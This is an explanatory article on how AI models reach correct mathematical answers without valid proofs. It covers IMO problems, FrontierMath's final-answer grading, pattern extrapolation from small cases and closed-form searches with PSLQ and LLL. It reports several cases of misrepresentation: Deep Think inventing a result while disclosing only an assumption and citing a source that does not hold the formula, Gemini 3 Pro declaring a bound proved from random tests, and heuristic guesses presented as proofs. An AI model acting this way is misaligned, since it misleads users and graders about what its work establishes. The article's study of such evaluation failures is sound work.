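# Correct Final Answers Without Valid Derivations in AI Mathematics

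## What it means to have the right answer without a derivation

Researchers often test language models on mathematics by comparing the final number or formula in a solution with a stored answer. A model can match that answer without establishing it, for example by extending a pattern from small cases, matching a decimal value to a known expression, assuming symmetry in the problem, relying on an unproved conjecture or recalling a similar result. A derivation establishes the answer through a chain of steps that are each proved or correctly cited. A solution with the right final answer but an invalid or incomplete derivation is a false positive.

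A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students, shows how someone can have the right answer without a derivation. Turbo the snail wants to cross a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns from the top row to the bottom row. Each row between the top and bottom rows hides exactly one monster, which makes 2022 in total, and no column contains more than one. Turbo moves between cells that share a side. If he meets a monster, he returns to the top row and starts a new attempt. The monsters don't move, and he remembers what he found in each cell. The task is to find the smallest n for which some strategy guarantees that he reaches the bottom row by his nth attempt.

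The right answer is 3. Going straight down one column after another also works, because one column has no monster, but it can take up to 2023 attempts. The research organisation Epoch AI gave the problem ten times to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a 2025 Google model that uses a large amount of computation on each question. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the model answered 3 in four attempts, with wrong reasoning each time, and 2022 in another four.

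Each time it answered 3, the model sent Turbo down two adjacent columns and then argued abstractly that a successful third attempt must exist, without ever giving its route. Such a route does exist for some arrangements. If column 1000 has its monster in row 1000 and column 1001 has its monster in row 1005, Turbo can walk down column 1001 to row 1001, step left into the cell just below the monster in column 1000, and follow that column to the bottom, since no column holds two monsters.

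If the second monster is moved up to row 1001, the two monsters are diagonally adjacent, and the second occupies the cell from which Turbo would have stepped left. To get round the pair on the left, he has to pass through row 999 to the left of column 1000. To get round on the right, he has to enter row 1002 to the right of column 1001. He has seen none of those cells, and whichever one he tries first may contain a monster. The model's strategy therefore does not guarantee that he succeeds by the third attempt.

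The olympiad coach Evan Chen gives a valid proof in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024). Two attempts can't guarantee success, because Turbo may meet a monster in the first cell he enters in row 2, and on the next attempt another in the first cell he enters in row 3. Three attempts are enough if he uses the following strategy. He first walks along row 2 until he finds its monster. If that monster is not at the edge of the board, he can reach the cell directly beneath it from the left or from the right. Row 3 has only one monster, which can block at most one of these routes, and the rest of the column below is clear. If the monster is at the edge, Turbo goes down a diagonal staircase leading away from it. He reaches the bottom unless a second monster stops him. If one does, every other cell in that monster's row is safe, so on his third attempt he follows the row back to the edge column and walks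 down.

### Final-answer grading and FrontierMath

Final-answer grading checks only whether a solution's last number or expression matches the stored answer, so Chen's proof and Deep Think's four failed arguments would earn the same mark. IMO judges mark the proof instead, but the contest has six problems a year and each solution takes a lot of work to grade.

That labour is the main reason benchmarks of research-style mathematics tend to ask for a number. Epoch AI, in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, describes evaluating mathematical papers as labour-intensive and error-prone even for humans. Graders also agree less about reasoning than about results. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, more than one evaluator graded each of 18 questions. Pairs of evaluators agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the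 solution contained incorrect logic. A program can compare two integers instantly, with no room for dispute. *First Proof* (2026) points out that a program that can grade an answer can also reward it during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries problems and its successes shape its later behaviour.

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a prominent benchmark of this kind, with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the benchmark has 338 problems after corrections in June 2026, with 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. They range from advanced undergraduate work to research problems that can take a specialist days. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, and Epoch AI has published only twelve of them so that a model cannot have read the answers online. OpenAI has access to a subset, though Epoch AI found no statistically significant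 difference between OpenAI models' results on those problems and on the rest. The answers are typically large integers or symbolic real numbers, which are exact expressions such as a combination of roots and logarithms. A correct answer earns one point, and anything else earns zero.

Yang-Hui He, a physicist and mathematician who joined the Tier 4 effort in 2025, remembers an even stricter requirement. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), he writes that every answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, and that this made a benchmark of hundreds of problems feasible. By contrast, First Proof, where people check the proofs, works in batches of ten problems.

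OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, up from 10% for Deep Think. Yang-Hui He concludes from scores of around 90% that AI can solve the generic well-defined research problem nine times out of ten. The scores support this for problems like those in the benchmark if "solve" means "produce the correct number". They don't establish whether AI can derive the answers that often, because some of the credited answers may be false positives, and only inspecting the solutions can show how many.

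Some newer benchmarks require more than a correct final answer. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 open problems that a model has to prove or disprove in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. A model gets no credit for guessing the right number. The drawback is that someone first has to translate every problem into Lean.

### Reasoning traces, write-ups and code tools

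A model may produce two texts that show how it got its answer, a reasoning trace written while it works and a write-up that presents the solution afterwards. Developers often hide the trace, so a judge has only the write-up, which may be tidier than the work behind it or may expose a weakness in that work. Epoch AI saw a write-up expose a weakness on another problem from the 2024 IMO. In some attempts, Deep Think seemed to have accepted an argument in its hidden trace, but then wrote in its solution that a step was missing.

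Many models can also run programs and read the output as they work. On FrontierMath, a model can run Python repeatedly, for up to 30 seconds at a time, with libraries for symbolic algebra and high-precision arithmetic. A program can complete a proof by checking every one of finitely many cases, provided that the program is correct and the list of cases is complete. But computing the first twenty terms of a sequence gives only evidence about the twenty-first. Models on FrontierMath are instructed to explain their reasoning before they submit an answer, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

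### Blind luck and informed guessing

A correct answer without a derivation is almost certainly not a lucky guess when the answer is a large number. There are 9 × 10¹⁹ positive integers with exactly 20 digits, so a solver that picked one at random a billion times would have about one chance in 90 billion of ever being right. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) relies on these low odds when it counts the problems that a model solves at least once in many runs. Random guessing scores about 0%, so extra runs do not produce correct answers by luck alone.

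A blind guess has no connection with the problem, while an informed guess draws on something true about it, such as computed examples, an accurate decimal, a remembered theorem, or a symmetry that happens to hold. When there are many possible answers, a correct one nearly rules out blind luck, but it is only weak evidence that the solver had a derivation. Suppose there are N possible answers, and a solver with partial information finds the right one with probability p. A correct answer then multiplies the odds of partial information against blind luck by p × N. If p is 1% and N is 10²⁰, that factor is 10¹⁸. But if a solver with a derivation is right 95% of the time and one with a good informed guess is right 80% of the time, a correct answer multiplies the odds of a derivation against an informed guess by only about 1.2.

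Requiring a longer answer does little to rule out correct answers without derivations. One of the public FrontierMath samples, by the number theorist Ken Ono, has an answer of about seventy digits. The problem defines a limit, α, and asks for a number built from α's minimal polynomial, the simplest polynomial with rational coefficients that has α as a root. The solver evaluates that polynomial at two primes, adds the values, raises the sum to a power and divides by another quantity that α determines. This arithmetic produces most of the digits. A solver who found the two primes, computed α to many decimals and correctly guessed its polynomial would get every digit right without proving the central step, that the polynomial is the right one.

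On a variant of another public sample problem, Epoch AI saw Deep Think try to derive the formula it needed but succeed only by computing small cases and guessing the general rule. Epoch AI says that the actual FrontierMath problems are designed to resist this approach, but that models can be quite good at it.

Turbo's answer is easier to guess, because 3 is a small number. The argument that rules out one or two attempts takes a few lines, and anyone who suspects a trick may then guess that this easy lower bound is the answer. Deep Think may also have remembered the answer, because the problem was public before the model's training data ended. For that reason, Epoch AI treated correct solutions only as evidence that the model could reproduce known results. Four correct answers in ten do not show whether the model guessed the answer or remembered it.

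### Five cases that a judge must tell apart

A heuristic step is one that the solver accepts without proof because it is plausible or fits the data. Solutions that reach the right answer differ in whether they contain such a step, whether the solver acknowledges it, and whether they contain anything false. The examples below all find the sum of the first 1000 odd numbers, which is 1,000,000.

| Case | Example |
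|---|---|
| Full derivation | "The kth odd number is k² − (k − 1)², so all the terms cancel except 1000²." |
| Derivation with a repairable gap | "By induction, the first n odd numbers add up to n²," with the routine induction step left out. |
| Heuristic answer that says it is heuristic | "The first sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16. I guess n², but I have not proved it." |
| Heuristic answer presented as proved | "The first sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which proves that the sum is always n²." |
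| Wrong reasoning that ends at the right number | "Any n whole numbers with equal gaps add up to n², so the sum is 1000²." |

How large a repairable gap can be depends on the standard. Under the olympiad standard in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a missing argument is substantial if it is nontrivial and the result depends on it, even if the final answer is correct. The paper's standard for expert-level solutions is more lenient. A gap is minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason why the route fails. A solution that omits a lemma can therefore fail under one standard and pass under the other, so a judge should choose the standard before reading. The rubric in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) also distinguishes load-bearing flaws from others. A flaw is not load-bearing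 if the argument still reaches the answer without the faulty sentence.

The same mathematics can be labeled as a heuristic argument or presented as a proof. The label affects what the reader is led to believe, but final-answer grading gives both versions full marks. Real solutions can mix the two. Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO concerns functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers that satisfy a certain condition, and asks for the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take. The answer is 2. In one of ten attempts, Deep Think found a function that reaches two values, which is a real and nontrivial part of the solution. It then had to show that no function reaches three. Epoch AI reports that the model instead fabricated a slightly different result and wrote that it could only assume that the bound followed. The solution disclosed this assumption but did not disclose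 that the result was invented.

Unlike an unproved heuristic, wrong reasoning contains a false step, which a counterexample can expose. The guess that the first n odd numbers add up to n² is true and only needs a proof. The claim that any n equally spaced numbers add up to n² is false, since 2, 4 and 6 add up to 12, not 9. Deep Think's Turbo solutions are also wrong reasoning because the diagonal arrangement refutes their strategy, so adding detail would not repair them.

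Solutions that use unusual methods are the hardest to classify, because a step that looks like a shortcut may be sound. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, classify a technique by its role in the solution. Testing candidate roots is legitimate if the search covers every possibility, but recalling a candidate and checking it against one condition is not legitimate if other candidates could pass the same check. They call a correct answer "solution hacking" when the solver replaced the essential step with a shortcut.

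In one example from Ren and colleagues, a solution they label a hack still proves its answer. The problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit integer. The model took the integer's sixth root, about 200,162, listed the primes nearby and multiplied runs of six until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because a local search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test. Yet the product matches exactly, and every integer has only one factorisation into primes, so the answer is proved. Jay Pantone, a specialist in analytic combinatorics, applied a different standard to two AI solutions to his Tier 4 problems. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, he calls both valid, while noting that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. A judge who is asked whether an answer has been established should accept the six primes,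 even if the problem failed to test what its author intended.

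## Extrapolating a pattern from small cases

Small-case extrapolation means computing a quantity for small inputs, guessing a rule from the results and applying that rule to the input in the question. Mathematicians routinely use it to find conjectures. It gives an informed guess unless a theorem limits which rules are possible, in which case it can give a proof.

The solver starts with a brute-force program that works directly from the definition, for example by listing every arrangement and counting, and runs it for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it becomes too slow. Next, the solver chooses an ansatz, a family of formulas with unknown coefficients, such as all polynomials of degree 3. The solver uses only the early terms to determine the coefficients, then tests the resulting formula on the later terms. If it predicts them correctly, the solver evaluates it at the target value of n, which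 is usually far too large for the program.

### How many terms a fit uses up

A polynomial of degree at most d has d + 1 coefficients, and each known value gives one linear equation for them. Any d + 1 values therefore determine exactly one such polynomial, because the difference between two different ones would have more roots than its degree allows. Since some polynomial always fits, a perfect fit to d + 1 values is no evidence for the formula. *Ansatz in a Nutshell* (Krityakierne and Thanatipanonda, 2022), a guide to these methods, tells the reader to check the polynomial against terms not used in the fit.

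A linear recurrence of order r gives each term as a fixed combination of the r terms before it. Finding its r unknown coefficients takes r equations. The first equation uses r + 1 terms and each further equation adds one more, so the fit uses 2r terms. For example, fitting a recurrence of order 2, a(n) = c₁a(n − 1) + c₂a(n − 2), to the list 1, 1, 2, 3 gives the equations 2 = c₁ + c₂ and 3 = 2c₁ + c₂, so both coefficients are 1. This is the Fibonacci rule, and the fifth term is the first that can test it. Some solvers instead fit a generating function, which is a power series whose coefficients are the terms of the sequence. For these recurrences the generating function is a ratio of two polynomials, and fitting it is equivalent to fitting the recurrence.

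The coefficients of a recurrence may also be polynomials in n. That family covers many more sequences and uses up more terms.

| Rule | Terms used by the fit |
|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree d | d + 1 |
| Recurrence of order r with constant coefficients | 2r |
| Recurrence of order r whose coefficients are polynomials of degree d | (r + 1)(d + 1) + r − 1 |

Only terms that were not used to find the rule can test it. If the rule exactly predicts a held-back ten-digit integer, the match is probably not a coincidence. But it is still not a proof, because adding a nonzero multiple of (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − m) to any rule that fits the first m values produces a different rule that also fits them. The sequence may also follow the simple rule over the computed range for a real reason that later stops applying, in which case even an exact match with large numbers is misleading. Trying one ansatz after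 another until one passes weakens the test further.

### When finitely many cases are a proof

The guess that the first n odd numbers add up to n² can be proved from three cases and a short argument about degree. The nth sum exceeds the one before by 2n − 1, which is a polynomial of degree 1 in n. A sequence whose steps form a polynomial of degree k is itself a polynomial of degree k + 1, so the sums form a polynomial of degree 2. Three values determine such a polynomial, so checking that the first three sums, 1, 4 and 9, equal n² proves the formula. Krityakierne and Thanatipanonda make the same point about sums of kth powers, where k + 2 values are enough.

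Ehrhart's theorem gives a bound of this kind in geometry. If a d-dimensional solid has flat faces and all its corners have integer coordinates, then the number of integer points inside it or on its surface after enlarging it n times is a polynomial in n of degree d. For example, the octahedron of points with |x| + |y| + |z| ≤ n contains 1, 7, 25 and 63 integer points for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Since the theorem guarantees a cubic, these four counts determine it as (2n + 1)(2n² + 2n + 3)/3, which proves that the count for n = 1000 is 1,335,336,001. If the corners have fractional coordinates, the coefficients can change with the remainder of n on division by some fixed number, so a single polynomial may not work for every n.

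Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician who has long promoted proofs by computer, applies the idea to linear recurrences with constant coefficients in *The C-finite Ansatz* (2011), where he objects to the common teaching that nobody can generalise from finitely many cases. If two sequences satisfy recurrences of orders L₁ and L₂, their sum satisfies one of order at most L₁ + L₂, and their term-by-term product one of order at most L₁L₂. Consider the identity F(n − 1)F(n + 1) − F(n)² = (−1)ⁿ for Fibonacci numbers. Each product has order at most 4 and (−1)ⁿ has order 1, so the difference between the two sides has order at most 9. Checking that this difference is zero for nine consecutive values of n therefore proves the identity for every n, because the recurrence makes all the other values zero too.

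The bound often comes from counting states. For example, to count the ways to cover a 4-by-n strip with dominoes, a solver can work column by column, remembering only which of the four cells in the next column are already covered. There are at most 2⁴ = 16 possibilities, so the counts satisfy a recurrence of order at most 16, and 32 terms are enough to find one. Yao and Zeilberger (2018), in *Untying The Gordian Knot via Experimental Mathematics*, use such bounds to make fitted generating functions rigorous.

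The fit is a proof here. The error at each term is the difference between the true value and the value that the fitted recurrence gives. These errors are combinations of shifted copies of the original sequence, so they satisfy the recurrence of order 16 that is known to exist. The fit makes the first 16 errors zero, so all later errors are zero too.

Anyone relying on a recurrence with polynomial coefficients also has to find the largest whole number at which the leading coefficient is zero. *Automated Proofs of Many Conjectured Recurrences in the OEIS* (Ekhad, Yang and Zeilberger, 2017) gives an example in which the coefficient of a(n) is n − 10^1000000. At n = 10^1000000 that coefficient is zero, so the recurrence does not determine the term. Two sequences that have agreed up to that point can differ from then on, so checking two initial values is not enough.

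### Patterns that fit and then fail

There aren't enough small numbers for all the roles they have to fill, a problem the number theorist Richard Guy named the "strong law of small numbers." He also worded it as "Capricious coincidences cause careless conjectures" (PrimePages, *law of small numbers*). Guy (1988) collected 35 patterns, mostly from number theory and discrete mathematics, that seem to appear in the first few cases, many of which fail in later ones.

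Checking a pattern against held-back terms doesn't always expose a coincidence. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, gives the example of e^((n−1)/2) rounded up to a whole number. From n = 0 the values are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and 55. A solver who fits a recurrence of order 2 to the first four terms gets the Fibonacci rule, which correctly predicts the next six. The value after that is 91, but the Fibonacci number is 89. The two sequences grow at similar rates, by factors of about 1.65 and 1.62 per step, and rounding hides the difference for the first ten terms.

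Leonhard Euler found a similarly misleading pattern in the coefficients of xⁿ in (1 + x + x²)ⁿ, which begin 1, 1, 3, 7, 19, 51, 141. Starting from the second term, tripling each term and subtracting the next gives 0, 2, 2, 6, 12, 30, 72 and 182. Each of these is the product of a Fibonacci number and the integer after it. By this rule the next value would be 21 × 22 = 462, but it is 464. *On Euler's "Misleading Induction", Andrews' "Fix", and How to Fully Automate them* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2013) shows how a computer can generate more cautionary examples of this type.

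#### Regions of a circle

If every pair of n points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines meet at one point inside the circle, the lines divide the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1 to 5. Doubling is a recurrence of order 1, so the first two terms determine it and the other three match it. But six points give 31 regions rather than 32, and seven and eight points give 57 and 99.

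The correct count comes from adding the lines one at a time. A new line that crosses k earlier lines has k + 1 pieces, each of which cuts one region in two. The total is therefore 1 plus the number of lines plus the number of crossings. Every two points give a line and every four points give one crossing, so the number of regions is 1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This equals the sum of the first five entries in row n − 1 of Pascal's triangle. Up to n = 5 those entries are the whole row, which sums to 2ⁿ⁻¹. At n = 6 the row has a sixth entry, a 1, which the formula leaves out, so the count is 31 instead of 32.

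The same five values also determine a polynomial of degree 4, which is the correct formula. A solver who compared the two rules on this evidence would prefer doubling, since it is simpler and correctly predicts the last three values from the first two, while the polynomial needs all five values to fit and leaves none to test it. At n = 100 the true count is 3,926,176, but doubling gives about 6 × 10²⁹. The argument about lines and crossings proves that the formula is a polynomial of degree 4, and once that is known, the five values are enough to prove which polynomial it is.

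#### The Borwein integrals

Let sinc(x) = sin(x)/x. The integral of sinc(x) from 0 to infinity is π/2. It stays exactly π/2 when the integrand is multiplied by sinc(x/3), then also by sinc(x/5), and so on up to sinc(x/13), so the first seven integrals are equal. Multiplying by sinc(x/15) as well lowers the value below π/2 by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹. *Surprising Sinc Sums and Integrals* (Baillie, Borwein and Borwein, 2007) gives the exact value, a rational multiple of π whose denominator has 30 digits.

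The reason becomes clear when each factor after the first is matched with an independent random number, the first uniform between −1/3 and 1/3, the next between −1/5 and 1/5, and so on. If S is the sum of these numbers, the average of cos(xS) is the product sinc(x/3)sinc(x/5)…. For a fixed s, the integral of sinc(x)cos(sx) is π/2 if s lies between −1 and 1, and 0 if s lies outside that range. The Borwein integral is therefore π/2 times the probability that S lies between −1 and 1.

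The largest possible total is 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/13, about 0.955. Because this is below 1, S can't leave the range, and the probability is 1. Adding 1/15 raises the largest total to about 1.022. Now S can pass 1, but only if all seven random numbers are close to their limits at once, so the loss is very small. Cook (2024), in *The Borwein integrals*, notes that the shortfall never exceeds 0.0000352, no matter how many more factors are added. A numerical check to ten decimal places would miss the first failure.

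How long the pattern lasts depends only on when the sum passes 1. *A Pattern That Eventually Fails* (2018) replaces 3, 5, 7… with 101, 201, 301…, and the sum takes about 1.5 × 10⁴³ terms to exceed 1. With 4, 9, 16…, the sum never exceeds 1, because 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is about 0.645, so the integral equals π/2 however many factors there are. Someone who computed the first seven integrals in each of these three families would get π/2 every time and could not tell from those results which pattern is permanent.

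### Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad

The last problem of the 2025 IMO asks for the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that leave exactly one uncovered cell in every row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. One natural attempt leaves a diagonal uncovered and places one strip on each side of the gap in every row. The first and last rows need only one strip, so an n × n grid takes 2n − 2 tiles. That is the true minimum for n = 1, 2 and 3.

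On a 4 × 4 grid the formula gives 6, but 5 tiles are enough if the uncovered cells are the second in row 1, the fourth in row 2, the first in row 3 and the third in row 4. A 2 × 2 tile then covers the centre, and four dominoes cover the rest. For n = 2025, the diagonal arrangement needs 4048 tiles, while the correct minimum is 2112.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that no language model found the right answer at the time, although experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the other five problems. Epoch AI inferred these failures from the lack of any partial credit. An OpenAI researcher said the company's model at least recognised that it did not have the answer.

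In *Vibe Reasoning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later gave the problem to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered 4048, adding that each row and column contributes about two rectangles. When the researchers told it to enumerate small cases, it ran an exact search and found minimums of 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11 for n = 2 to 8. It then dropped 2n − 2 and proposed (3n − 1)/2, rounded down.

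That second rule matches all seven values but is also wrong. It gives 13 for n = 9, where the minimum is 12, and 3037 for n = 2025. It also fails at n = 1, where it gives 1 tile even though the grid's only cell has to stay uncovered. The search started at n = 2, so it missed the only small case that refutes the rule. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 3037, using 3n/2 rounded down, a formula that already fails at n = 2.

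The exact values up to n = 9 all equal n − 3 + ⌈2√n⌉. From n = 2 to n = 8, the term ⌈2√n⌉ rises by 1 at every second step, so the values match a straight line with slope 3/2, rounded to whole numbers. The term does not rise at n = 9, where that pattern predicts it should, and its later rises become rarer. No polynomial or recurrence with constant coefficients can reproduce this growth for all n, so computing more terms and raising the degree or order would not have fixed the fit.

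GPT-5 found the right formula only after the researchers pointed out that 2025 is 45² and suggested looking at perfect squares. For n = k², the rule is k² + 2k − 3, which gives 5, 12, 21 and 32 for k = 2 to 5. The last two values had weaker support because exhaustive search was already infeasible at n = 16. An explicit tiling could show that 21 tiles are enough for that case, but not that 20 are too few.

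The correct answer of 2112 was therefore still a guess without a separate proof that no tiling uses fewer tiles. Gemini 3 Pro, given the formula, proposed choosing n + 2√n − 3 cells such that no tile can cover two of them. In a condensed transcript, it tested its way of choosing them on 100 random arrangements of a 10 × 10 grid, succeeded in 98% of them and declared the bound established. A lower bound has to hold for every arrangement, so that test could not establish it. Wu and colleagues still consider the finished proof complete, and note that its construction agrees with a published human solution.

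Their runs also show that the data can be wrong before any fitting starts. In one successful attempt, an early request to check the code exposed a subtle bug in the enumeration. In an unsuccessful attempt, nobody asked for such a check, and the model drew its conclusions from incorrect counts.

### The stack-sorting problem

Deep Think guessed a formula from small cases for a variant of a public FrontierMath problem. The formula concerns stack-sorting, a procedure that partly sorts a list of different numbers. It moves the largest number to the end, then does the same separately to the part that stood before that number and the part that stood after it. The list 2, 3, 1 becomes 2, 1, 3, while every other ordering of 1, 2 and 3 comes out fully sorted. A descent is a place where a number is followed by a smaller one. *Sample Problems in FrontierMath* presents the public problem as finding the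 expected number of descents after stack-sorting a random ordering of 10¹² numbers.

*Troupes, Cumulants, and Stack-Sorting* (Defant, 2020) proves an exact formula for the average number of descents that remain after one pass of stack-sorting n numbers. The average grows like (3 − e)n. The proof uses free probability, an advanced theory of random quantities whose order of multiplication matters, but guessing the formula requires much simpler mathematics. Over all orderings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 numbers, the averages are 0, 0, 1/6 and 5/12. Adding 1 to each average and dividing by n + 1 gives 1/2, 1/3, 7/24 and 17/60. Each term is smaller than the one before it, by 1/6, 1/24 and 1/120, which are 1/3!, 1/4! and 1/5!. If this pattern continues, the terms approach 1/2 − (1/3! + 1/4! + 1/5! + …), which equals 3 − e.

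Deep Think's variant needs the same formula. Epoch AI reports that in some attempts the model recalled the formula instead of guessing it, but credited a paper from 2000 that does not contain it. When asked for the source, the model named the right paper but gave the wrong journal and broken links. GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy also solved the variant, though no model did so every time. Recalling a proved formula can support a valid solution once someone corrects the citation, whereas extrapolating the same formula from small cases leaves it without a proof.

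Two further shortcuts would reach the right number here by luck. The first is to use only the growth rate, which gives (3 − e) × 10¹², or about 281,718,171,540.95. The exact expectation is about 0.72 lower, and both round down to 281,718,171,540, but for most other lengths a difference of that size would change the rounded-down result. The second is to calculate the probability of a descent at the first position and assume that all positions behave alike. Defant proved that this probability also tends to 3 − e, which he calls a mysterious coincidence, but the probability at the second position appears to have a different limit.

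### Signs of extrapolation and quick checks

In a write-up, the clearest sign of extrapolation is a short list of values followed by a general formula, with a phrase such as "the pattern suggests" or "computation confirms" between them. The solution often doesn't use the problem's definition after that. In a record of code runs, the equivalent is an exhaustive search that stops at n = 8 or so, followed by one evaluation of the formula at the target value. Some solutions call the argument an induction but only check a few more cases where the inductive step should be. The inequality benchmark IneqMath classifies general conclusions drawn from such checks as "toy case" errors. In an optimisation problem, another sign is a construction with no argument that it is optimal.

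The quickest check is to count how many of the listed terms were needed to fit the rule. If a solution lists six terms and fits a recurrence of order 3, the fit uses all six and leaves none to test the rule. The next check is to try the rule at n = 0 or n = 1. The answer there is usually obvious, and solvers tend to skip these cases. A judge who can run code should then compute one or two terms beyond the list, preferably at inputs that share a special feature with the target. For a target of 2025, n = 9 is a better test than n = 10, because both 9 and 2025 are squares.

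A rough bound can sometimes refute a rule without computing more terms. In the circle problem, there can't be more crossings than ways to choose four points, so the number of regions grows no faster than a multiple of n⁴, and doubling must eventually fail. The Borwein integrals instead require looking for a quantity that grows with n and could cross a limit, like the sum that passes 1.

If the rule passes all these checks, the judge should ask whether the solution names a theorem that bounds the rule's degree or order. A solution that does so, meets the theorem's conditions and uses enough correct terms has derived its answer. Otherwise the formula remains a conjecture, however many cases agree. For example, Defant checked another statement about stack-sorting, that certain polynomials have only real roots, for every n up to 33, and published it as a conjecture.

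## Identifying an exact value from its decimal digits

A problem that asks for one number, such as the value of an integral, may offer no smaller cases to extrapolate from. A solver can instead compute the number to many decimal places and search for a closed form with the same decimals. A closed form is an exact expression built from standard constants and functions, such as π²/6 for 1.644934….

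To search systematically, the solver lists some candidate constants and looks for whole numbers, not all zero, that combine them with the target to give zero. For a target x and candidates c₁, c₂ and so on, the aim is

a₀x + a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … = 0

to the available precision. If a₀ isn't zero, dividing by it gives a formula for x. The same search can find other kinds of formula. With the list 1, x, x², x³ and so on, it finds a polynomial that has x as a root, which is the step a solver could guess in Ken Ono's FrontierMath problem. With logarithms, it finds products of powers, because ln(2π³) = ln 2 + 3 ln π.

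An integer relation algorithm finds these whole numbers. The two in common use are PSLQ, by Helaman Ferguson, and LLL, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász invented in 1982.

### How PSLQ and LLL work

For two numbers, Euclid's method for finding common divisors is enough. The solver subtracts a whole multiple of the smaller number from the larger and repeats this with what is left. Bailey and Borwein (2020), in *PSLQ*, discuss a fourfold integral, C₄, that comes from the Ising model of magnetism. Its value is about 0.7011998602. A natural candidate constant is ζ(3) = 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + …, which is about 1.2020569032. Euclid's method then gives these remainders:

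| Combination | Value |
|---|---|
| ζ(3) − C₄ | 0.5008570430 |
| 2C₄ − ζ(3) | 0.2003428172 |
| 3ζ(3) − 5C₄ | 0.1001714086 |
| 12C₄ − 7ζ(3) | 0.0000000000 |

The last line suggests that C₄ = 7ζ(3)/12, which is true and has a formal proof.

With three or more numbers, the solver also has to choose which ones to subtract from which. PSLQ keeps a list of remainders, one for each input number, and a table of integers that records how each remainder combines the inputs. It repeatedly swaps two neighbouring entries and then subtracts rounded multiples of some entries from others. A second table, H, determines which entries to swap. In Bailey and Broadhurst's *Parallel Integer Relation Detection*, the algorithm finds the row i in which γⁱ times the diagonal entry of H has the largest absolute value, where γ is a constant of at least √(4/3), and swaps entries i and i + 1. PSLQ stops when a remainder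 is zero to the working precision or when it runs out of digits.

H also rules out relations with small coefficients. At every stage, the squares of any relation's coefficients must add up to at least 1/M², where M is the size of the largest diagonal entry of H. A failed search therefore still gives a minimum size for the coefficients. For example, ζ(3) is exactly 5/2 times a certain fast-converging series, and mathematicians wondered whether ζ(5) had an equally simple ratio to the matching series. Bailey and Broadhurst report that if this ratio is a root of a polynomial of degree 25 or less, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients must exceed 2 × 10³⁷.

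LLL turns the search into a problem about short vectors. Each input number gets a vector with a 1 in its own position, zeros in the other positions, and a final coordinate equal to the number times 10ᴰ, rounded to an integer. A sum of whole multiples of these vectors lists the coefficients, followed by the scaled total. The relation for C₄ gives (12, −7, 0), which is very short compared with starting vectors whose last coordinates are around 10¹⁰. To find such a vector, LLL subtracts whole multiples of earlier vectors from later ones and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order of size. It always returns some vector, so the user has to decide whether the result is meaningful.

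Bailey and Borwein cite a comparison in which PSLQ reliably found relations once the precision was close to the minimum needed. LLL sometimes found a relation at one precision but missed it at a somewhat higher one.

### The signs of a real relation

In the table for C₄, the remainders shrink by factors of about two and then drop to zero in all ten places. PSLQ behaves the same way on longer lists. Its remainders shrink gradually until it reaches a relation, when the smallest one suddenly drops to about 10⁻ᵖ, where p is the number of digits in use. Bailey and Borwein regard a sudden drop by a factor of at least 10²⁰ as a nearly certain sign that the relation is real. Ten digits are too few to show such a drop, so a careful solver would compute C₄ to 50 digits and run the search again.

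The coefficients should also be small compared with the precision. *The Ramanujan Library* (2024) measures this with a ratio it calls the return on investment, which is the number of binary digits of precision divided by the number of coefficients plus the total number of binary digits in them. For the coefficients 12 and −7, the divisor is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Ten decimal digits are about 33 binary digits, so the ratio is about 3.7, and at 50 decimal digits it rises to about 18. A ratio near 1 means the coefficients contain about as much information as the input, so the match is probably an accident.

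*λ∞* (2026) gives an example of such accidents. It reports a search for a closed form for a new constant that comes from a matrix of least common multiples of primes. Two LLL outputs over a list of 22 numbers had coefficients reaching 5.90 × 10¹¹ and shared no entries, and the paper rejects both as numerical noise.

### How many digits a search needs

A search over n numbers, including the target, with integer coefficients of up to d digits needs about n × d digits of precision to avoid accidental matches. If the coefficients can be positive or negative, there are about (2 × 10ᵈ)ⁿ ways to choose them, and the resulting totals spread over a range proportional to 10ᵈ. With D digits of precision, each input has an error of about 10⁻ᴰ, which a coefficient near 10ᵈ magnifies, so the solver can't distinguish a total below about 10^(d − D) from zero. That threshold is about 10⁻ᴰ of the range, so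 about one choice in 10ᴰ passes by accident. The expected number of accidental relations is roughly 10^(nd − D), ignoring the factor 2ⁿ. This number is small only when D is larger than nd.

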